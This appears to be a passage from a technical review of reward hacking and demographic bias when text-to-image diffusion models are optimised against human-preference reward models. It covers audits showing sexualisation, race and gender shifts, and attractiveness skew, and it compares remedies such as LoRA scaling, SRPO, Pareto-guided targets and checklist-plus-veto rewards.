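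Telling a 55 percent preference from an even split takes roughly 400 independent comparisons, so developers can't have people compare images after every update. They can do so at a few points during training, chosen by how far the reward has risen. Asking raters about realism and the match to the prompt separately from overall appeal also helps, because a rater who only glances at each pair may well pick the more colourful picture, which is the same preference the scorer learned.

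## Whose preferences do these rewards carry, and what do they do to pictures of people?

Preference models reflect the tastes of the app users, hobbyists and paid annotators whose choices trained them, and developers have published little about who these people are. Optimizing images for these models' scores can change the people pictured in ways the prompt didn't ask for. Depending on the reward, they may lose clothing, look younger, or change apparent race or gender. The most detailed evidence comes from *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of widely used image rewards.

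### Who supplied the choices

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. By publication, 6,394 people had made choices, but the paper doesn't give their ages, genders or countries. Taylor and colleagues quote a warning from the makers of the aesthetic predictor's AI-generated training set that its volunteer raters were largely Western, educated and rich, and mostly AI developers and enthusiasts.

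Taylor and colleagues also searched the captions of LAION's pictures. Pictures whose captions mention women scored 6.5 or higher more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people did so less often. In a separate test on the Metropolitan Museum of Art's collection, none of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher. The predictor tends to give three-dimensional objects low scores, which may explain part of this result.

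Some of the preference data is sexual. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues blocked certain phrases and banned users who generated NSFW ("not safe for work") pictures, but they acknowledge that some remained and planned to remove more in later versions. Even so, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) warns of NSFW prompts in the second version, and Magid and colleagues cite a study that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes the first HPS dataset, which has 25,205 choices from a public Discord server and contains some NSFW pictures. For HPS v2, the developers had a language model clean up the prompts first.

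### More sexualised pictures, especially of women

Magid and colleagues first tested how following each reward's gradient changes a generator's output. They used three one-step generators and ran 100 ReNO updates on the starting noise of each picture. The prompts asked for full-body photos of a man or a woman, usually doing something ordinary such as riding a bike or holding a book. Many also named a race or ethnicity.

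A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels, from neutral to highly NSFW, before and after optimisation. Magid and colleagues counted everything above neutral as NSFW, so the results include mild cases. With PickScore, the NSFW rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper gives these figures as "19%" and "7%", but its formula subtracts the rate before optimisation from the rate after, so they are not relative increases.

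PickScore also increased the proportion of bare skin, 2.3 times as much for women as for men. It raised the NSFW rate most with the PixArt-α generator, by 25 points. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

The sexual content in Pick-a-Pic is a plausible cause of PickScore's larger effect. Retraining PickScore without the sexual pictures and repeating the audit would test this directly.

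### Changes of race and gender

For the next experiment, Magid and colleagues used prompts that named only an occupation, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators produce little variety from such prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor. The search often failed for less common combinations. They ended up with 1,114 pictures of White people, 461 of Black people, 147 of Asian people and 78 of Latino people.

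They then optimised the noise for each reward without changing the prompt. To classify the person in each picture, they compared its CLIP vector with average vectors for photos of real people who had reported their own race and gender. The table shows the percentage of pictures that changed category:

| Reward | Black to White | Asian to White | Latino to White | Female to male | Male to female |
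|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 16.2 | 12.6 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 38.6 | 9.6 |
| CLIP similarity | 32.8 | 40.1 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 13.4 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Control | 10.4 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

HPS and ImageReward turned more than 80 percent of the Black subjects White, while almost all the White subjects stayed White. PickScore had the worst effect on sexualisation but did little to make people White. It turned 16.1 percent of the White subjects Black, compared with 2.3 percent for the control.

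The control is a formula that measures fine detail in a picture, using the same kind of frequency analysis as JPEG. (The main text says it rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement penalises fine detail.) It has no training data, so it can't have learned anyone's preferences about how people look. Any changes under the control must come from something else, such as the optimisation itself, the generator's biases or classification errors. These could explain the roughly 10 percent of Black subjects who turned White under the control, but are very unlikely to explain the 86 percent who did under HPS.

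Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. With HPS, only 23.6 percent of Black subjects then turned White. This suggests that the direction of the reward gradient matters, not just how much the noise changes.

Even with the control, some of the shift towards White subjects could come from the generator. The researchers had to search for noise that gave less typical subjects, and a reward that changes a picture a lot may return it to the generator's usual output.

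The classifier could also mislead, because it uses CLIP vectors and several of the rewards build on CLIP. Optimising such a reward might move a picture's vector without changing the person much. But measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because ImageReward builds on a different network and had nearly the same effect as HPS, while PickScore builds on CLIP and did not have that effect.

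### Different scores for matched pictures

To find out where these shifts come from, Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. The match is imperfect, since earrings, facial hair or small background details can differ too. For each reward and prompt, they fitted the score $s$ with

$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}).$$

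If the rewards measured only image quality, all the coefficients except $\beta_0$ should be close to zero, but they weren't. The gender gaps were largest for prompts about occupations, which made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps in a set of synthetic faces. The gaps were smaller for pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these details also indicated the job.

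The gender gaps also correlated with women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics, as rewards tended to score women higher for jobs that mostly women do and men higher for jobs that mostly men do. However, rewards scored men higher for a substantial number of majority-female occupations, but didn't score women higher for any majority-male ones. A generator that follows such a score would probably show nurses and pilots with an even more stereotypical gender split than the workforce has.

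HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. This fits the shift towards White subjects in the noise experiments. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model's answer probability, ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. VQAScore wasn't trained on human preferences, so this kind of bias doesn't come only from preference data.

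### Attractive faces

The audit covers only one optimisation method and generators that work in a single step. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, also tested methods that change the generator's weights. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and a small face generator on PickScore with DRaFT. Predicted attractiveness rose in both cases. The small generator's faces also became younger and more often female, and many non-White faces became White.

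This bias probably begins with the raters. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when both faces were real photographs. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the researchers asked about "image fidelity/quality" rather than "aesthetic preference". Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

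The scores differ in line with the raters' instructions, which stressed personal preference for Pick-a-Pic and fidelity for ImageReward. When Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look more or less attractive, the size of the edit correlated at 0.68 with HPSv2.1 and 0.64 with PickScore, but only 0.30 with ImageReward. Yet ImageReward was one of the two rewards that turned most non-White subjects White in the audit, so a reward can do well on one bias and badly on another.

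Reward optimization can make faces more attractive even when the prompt describes an unattractive one. For "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α's pictures had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 ReNO updates with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures now contradicted the prompt.

In a related test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. In the audit, HPS changed slightly more women into men than men into women. The two tests used different prompts and classifiers, and Magid and colleagues don't specify which version of HPS they used. Experiments on video show that the version could matter a lot.

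### Gender and ethnicity in video

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced social bias from people's choices to finished videos. They first looked at choices between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. In HPS v2's training data, raters preferred the pictures of men for 18 of 26 actions, such as cooking or running. Pick-a-Pic's users preferred the pictures of women for 11 of 18, but chance alone would give at least 11 about a quarter of the time.

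Next, they scored pictures of men and women under prompts that didn't mention gender. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women slightly higher, by 0.10 and 0.12. Finally, they trained a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter2 on each reward, by backpropagating from the decoded frames. The prompts for this table name an ethnicity but not a gender, and the percentages follow from the published bias scores:

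| Training reward | Videos showing men |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |

The changes match the direction of each reward's bias, and a small preference for women caused a large shift. But other parts of the training matter too. T2V-Turbo, which added video-text rewards to HPSv2.1, raised the share of men from 88 to 92 percent.

Ethnicity changed less, partly because the videos had little variety to begin with. When the prompt specified only "a person", about 89 percent of the original generator's videos showed someone White. Based on the published scores, that share was 87 percent after training on HPSv2.0, 93 percent with HPSv2.1 and 88 percent with PickScore. Three VLMs classified the videos, and they agreed with people less well on ethnicity than on gender.

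Preference training also made a person's appearance more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos with the same perceived gender in every frame rose from 88.5 to 98.3 percent. That is a technical improvement, but fewer videos were ambiguous about gender and more videos showed men.

### Corrections to the reward

Cai and colleagues tried to reduce the skew with a deliberately biased reward. They fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary preference data mixed with 2.94 million pairs in which the picture of a woman always counted as better. Training a generator on this reward reduced the share of men from 90 to 65 percent. Reversing the labels raised it to 98 percent. But a counter-biased reward doesn't naturally stop at an even split, so developers would have to tune the data mix for each generator.

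Mannering and colleagues corrected the score itself, replacing the original score $S$ with $\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$, where $A$ is a face's predicted attractiveness. They used 1,000 sample pictures to choose coefficients that make the score as independent of attractiveness as possible without changing it much. On 9,000 other pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

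They tested this correction on finished pictures, not as a training reward. In direct optimisation, the gradient would also pass through the attractiveness predictor, so the generator could learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* removes demographic information before computing the reward. It finds a direction $d$ of length 1 in CLIP's image features that predicts race or gender, then replaces the image vector $v$ with

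$$v' = v - (v\cdot d)\,d .$$

The reward no longer changes when $v$ moves along $d$, so its gradient with respect to $v$ has no component in that direction. In experiments on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, this restored most of the variety in race and gender that preference training had removed. The experiments used GRPO and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse pictures. A direct method might be harder to correct this way, because its gradient could still follow demographic cues that the removed directions don't capture.

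## Which remedies reduce reward hacking, and by how much?

Changing the reward or adding more rewards has produced the largest improvements in human evaluations. The SRPO method raised the share of FLUX.1-dev images that raters called excellent for realism from 8 to 39 percent. Adding checklists to a preference model, among other changes, raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points on a public leaderboard, enough to win about 60 percent of votes against the original. Keeping the generator close to its original state is simpler and can preserve variety, but it limits real improvements as well as hacking. These studies used different generators and raters, so their figures can't be used to rank the remedies.

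### Limiting the change to the weights

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the pictures got worse. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the generator from moving away from the original throughout training. LoRA scaling shrinks the change made by training after it finishes, by multiplying the added LoRA weights by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared the three remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and using PickScore as the held-out reward. LoRA scaling worked best, although the paper shows this only in a plot, without exact figures. It is also the most convenient, because $\alpha$ can be changed after a single training run, while each strength of the KL penalty needs a new run. They chose $\alpha = 0.75$ for a generator trained on three rewards at once.

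The comparison was a little unfair to the KL penalty, because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step, as the squared difference between the trained and original networks' noise predictions. A penalty on every step might have done better. PickScore is also an imperfect check, since it uses the same CLIP model as HPSv2.

None of the three methods separates good changes from bad ones. For example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 reduces both an improvement in composition and an unwanted purple tint.

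### Stopping at a target score

Another way to limit training is to stop rewarding a picture once its score is high enough. A hinge loss does this with a threshold $C$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; C - r(x,c)\big).$$

The gradient is the ordinary reward gradient below the threshold and zero above it, so the reward does not push scores far beyond the range of the reward model's data.

The threshold $C$ is hard to choose because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* shows this variation with 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts. Suppose $C$ is 0.30. If good pictures for one prompt never score above 0.27, training keeps trying to raise their scores and may eventually exploit a flaw in the reward. If ordinary pictures for another prompt already score 0.31, training never improves them.

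The paper attributes much of reward hacking to a universal target $C$, but it writes the usual loss as $C - r$, without the maximum. Because $C$ is a constant, it doesn't affect the gradient of that loss. It matters only if the gradient falls to zero at the target, as with a hinge or a squared error.

Setting a separate target for each prompt has had mixed results. The same researchers tried this with four rewards, using the squared distance between each score and an estimate of the best score for that prompt. Only 10.8 percent of pictures improved on all four rewards, slightly fewer than with ordinary weighted sums. CoRe, the video method that keeps refitting its reward, had more success with a relative target, the score of a real video for the same prompt.

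### Using the original generator for the early steps

Reward training often makes pictures for the same prompt look alike. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by running the original generator for the early steps, when composition and poses form, then switching to the trained one.

With standard ReFL training, the trained generator had to run for at least 30 of the 40 steps to make high-quality pictures. ImageReFL therefore trains the generator specifically for late steps. It adds noise to a real picture, runs the remaining sampling steps and backpropagates the reward through the final one. A standard denoising loss on the real picture limits overfitting, and every fourth update is a standard ReFL update. After this training, 10 late steps were enough for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for SDXL.

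The table shows results after training on HPSv2.1, whose scores are multiplied by 100. Diversity is the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt.

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL with original early steps | 36.83 | 22.00 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 0.220 |
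| SDXL, ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 0.153 |
| SDXL, ReFL with original early steps | 37.02 | 23.25 | 0.232 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 0.212 |

Switching between generators produces all of the gain in diversity, even without the new training. ImageReFL's main contribution is better quality from fewer trained steps.

The 20 participants in a study judged ImageReFL's pictures more diverse than ReFL's in 69 to 77 percent of comparisons. They also judged them more attractive in 69 to 73 percent of comparisons for three of the four combinations of generator and reward, but in 46 percent for the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1. ImageReFL needs two sets of weights during sampling, which takes a lot of memory for a large generator. LoRA would largely avoid this problem, because the program could switch off the added matrices for the early steps.

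### Keeping optimised noise typical

ReNO's penalty on the starting noise depends only on the noise's norm. An array that alternates between +1 and −1 has almost exactly the norm expected of random noise, even though it is a regular pattern.

Hwang and colleagues therefore penalise several properties of the noise $\epsilon$, which has $D$ values:

$$L = \left|\frac{1}{D}\sum_j \epsilon_j\right| + \left|\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_j \epsilon_j^2}-1\right| + 25\,L_{\text{power}} .$$

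The first two terms keep the mean near 0 and the typical size near 1. For the third, the method shuffles the values and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. It then averages the waves' strengths in groups of 16 and penalises each average's distance from 0.875, roughly the average for random noise.

In a test that started from a checkerboard, minimising ReNO's penalty left the pattern visible after 10,000 updates, while minimising the new penalty removed it. The removal is slightly puzzling, because shuffling a checkerboard already makes its frequencies look random. Perhaps each new shuffle pushes the values in different directions and gradually scrambles the pattern.

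The new penalty gave higher HPSv2 and ImageReward scores than ReNO's throughout 500 updates, with a one-step version of FLUX as the generator and the aesthetic predictor as the reward. It also reached a higher aesthetic score, so it didn't reduce hacking merely by slowing the optimisation. Hwang and colleagues again plot these results without giving exact figures, and they warn that a low penalty doesn't guarantee typical noise. A run of 500 updates takes about 10 minutes per picture on an A6000 GPU.

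### Cancelling a bias with a second wording

Except for RSA-FT, which smooths out some of the steep errors in the reward, every method so far leaves the reward's errors in place. Smoothing does not remove a steady preference for a colour. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims, without giving measurements, that three reward models have such biases: HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple pictures and ImageReward favours overexposed areas.

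Their remedy, SRPO, scores the same picture under two wordings of the prompt. One begins with a desired quality, such as "Realistic photo", and the other with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render". For a CLIP-type reward with image vector $f(x)$ and text vectors $C_1$ and $C_2$, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{SRPO}}(x) = f(x)\cdot C_1 - f(x)\cdot C_2 = f(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2).$$

SRPO rewards the difference between a picture's scores under two wordings, such as "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". Suppose a picture scores 0.30 with the first wording and 0.28 with the second. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference is still 0.02, so SRPO doesn't reward the tint. Subtraction doesn't cancel a bias that depends on the wording, so SRPO still rewards red tints if they raise the score more for "Realistic photo" than for "CG Render".

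Both wordings contain the whole prompt, so much of the reward for following the prompt probably cancels too. The GenEval score did fall slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. A variant uses $C_2 + k(C_1-C_2)$ as the text vector. It keeps the shared part, including its biases, and lets the developer choose the weight $k$ of the difference.

SRPO also changes how the gradient reaches early steps. Its training procedure, Direct-Align, adds known noise to a finished picture. The generator removes a small part of this noise, and the procedure subtracts the rest exactly. The reward therefore scores a fairly clear picture even at high noise levels, where a one-step clean estimate would be blurry.

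Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model for every method, using their own code for ReFL and DRaFT-LV. Trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last three columns give the percentage of top ratings:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
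| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did slightly worse than the original generator, so the paired wording must account for nearly all of SRPO's gain. HPSv2.1 didn't rise with SRPO, so a developer who relied on that score would have missed the improvement. However, SRPO was aimed at realism, which is also what the raters judged, so part of its lead may come from a better target rather than from cancelling biases.

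Word choice is limited to words that the reward model represents well. "Painting", the most frequent word in HPSv2's training prompts, gave the best style control. "Cyberpunk", which is rarer, produced grid-like artifacts.

Shen and colleagues also trained Direct-Align on different parts of the noise range, with PickScore as the reward. Annotators marked the worst of three pictures as hacked if it was too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. Training only on the last quarter, where little noise remains, led to clearly more hacking than training on the first quarter. This does not necessarily contradict ImageReFL, which applies the reward mainly to late steps, because the two studies examined different damage. Late training can keep compositions varied and still spoil textures and colours.

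### Several rewards at once

When two rewards have opposite biases, combining them can partly offset both. Shen and colleagues mention using CLIP similarity, which tends towards dark pictures, to counter HPSv2.1's oversaturation, but they argue that adding the two rewards only trades one bias against the other.

A weighted sum also needs weights that suit the rewards' very different gradients. Even with good weights, a large gain on one reward can mask a loss on another in the total. In the Pareto paper, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP similarity alone for 400 updates raised that score by 7.3 percent but lowered HPS by 2.8 percent.

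The PG-OT method sets targets that require progress on several rewards together. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. For each prompt, the original generator makes 50 pictures, and those that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier. With two rewards, the frontier might contain pictures that score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8), since each is better than the other on one reward.

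During training, optimal transport matches the new, dominated pictures to the frontier in the way that minimises the total squared distance between their scores. The matching covers the whole group, so different pictures can move towards different targets. The gradient of this distance passes through the rewards and the last two sampling steps.

Training began with CLIP similarity, HPS, ICT and HP as rewards. GPT-4o checked the pictures at intervals for early signs of hacking. When it found them, training dropped the reward responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint, until only ICT and HP remained. The next stage used the trained generator's own best pictures as targets, which let the scores rise further.

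PG-OT improved both ICT and HP for 48.0 percent of pictures, compared with at most 29.5 percent for weighted sums and 36.2 percent for training on HP alone. It improved all four rewards for 17.1 percent of pictures, compared with 13.4 percent for the best weighted sum. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all four would improve for about 6 percent of pictures.

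Ten annotators preferred PG-OT's pictures to the original generator's in 76 percent of comparisons, to those from a weighted sum in 80 percent, and to those from training on HP alone in 61 percent. A good single reward therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. PG-OT adds little computation. Computing the first frontiers took two hours, about 12 percent of the training time, and each update took 3 percent longer.

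### Checklists and vetoes in the Arena study

The strongest test with ordinary users comes from Arena, a company whose website collects blind votes between pictures from different generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, using a VLM with 27 billion weights and an added output layer. They used either this model or PickScore to train FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, which needs only the pictures' scores.

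Training on a preference reward alone achieved very little. The Arena reward's best checkpoint won 50.7 percent of comparisons with the original generator, and PickScore's best won 46.1 percent. With either reward, the pictures followed their prompts less closely as training went on.

Ban and colleagues then added two checklists, which a second VLM answers. The first uses about 18 questions per prompt to check whether each picture contains the requested content. The second checks for unwanted additions, but only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, because someone who types "cat in red moccasins" probably welcomes some invention. Before summing the rewards, they put them on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

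After this first round, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring hacks: garbled text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. For each, they wrote a detector with the power to veto the preference reward. If $z$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, training uses

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

A hacked picture that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores −0.5 keeps that score. Pictures without the hack get no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors.

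Finally, they averaged the LoRA weights from a run with vetoes and a run without. The table shows how often each version beat the original generator on 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge:

| Rewards in training | With the Arena reward | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus checklist of unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
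| Plus vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The checklists accounted for most of the improvement. Vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator did well on, which probably explains why averaging helped. Counting the detectors' verdicts as an ordinary extra reward instead of a veto gave win rates of only 52.6 and 41.9 percent.

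The benefit of the 5 million votes is less certain, because with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final PickScore version did better than the Arena version (62.3 versus 57.2 percent).

In blind votes on Arena's website, the original FLUX.2-dev scored 1133, the version with checklists 1190, and the averaged version 1202. Each score has an uncertainty of about 13 points, so the step from 1190 to 1202 could be chance, but the total gain of 69 points is too large to explain that way. Arena supplied the votes for both the reward and the test, which may have raised the scores. A second generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1204 to 1224 with checklists and an added reward for accurate lettering. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

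### The Arena recipe with reward gradients

Most of this recipe could work with direct reward optimisation, although Ban and colleagues didn't try it. Both preference rewards are differentiable. PickScore would be much easier to use, because the Arena reward's weights alone take 54 GB at 16-bit precision.

The checklists would need to use the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer. Some questions depend on others. For example, "is the cat black?" counts as "no" if there is no cat. Multiplying the probabilities would keep this rule smooth. If the probability of a cat is 0.5 and the probability that it is black is 0.8, the question about its color would score 0.4. The decision to use the second checklist depends only on the prompt, so it needs no gradient.

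Putting the scores on a common scale wouldn't be enough for a direct method, because a reward can vary little between pictures and still have a steep gradient. Developers might need to rescale the gradients.

In a direct method, a veto doesn't need a differentiable detector, because it can switch off the preference gradient for a hacked picture. But its effect would be weaker than in DiffusionNFT, which compares pictures for the same prompt. There, a veto lowers a picture's score relative to the others, so training can move away from it, while a direct method would only stop pushing that picture further. The veto would also have to cover pictures with below-average scores. In the Arena formula they keep their negative score, which discourages them, but in a direct method their gradient would still point towards a higher score and perhaps a worse hack.

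Averaging LoRA weights works whether or not training uses reward gradients, but the gain depends on which runs are averaged. Averaging two checkpoints from the same Arena run helped much less than combining the runs with and without vetoes. In the PG-OT experiments, which used reward gradients, averages of four single-reward runs improved all four rewards for only about 11 percent of pictures, fewer than weighted sums did.
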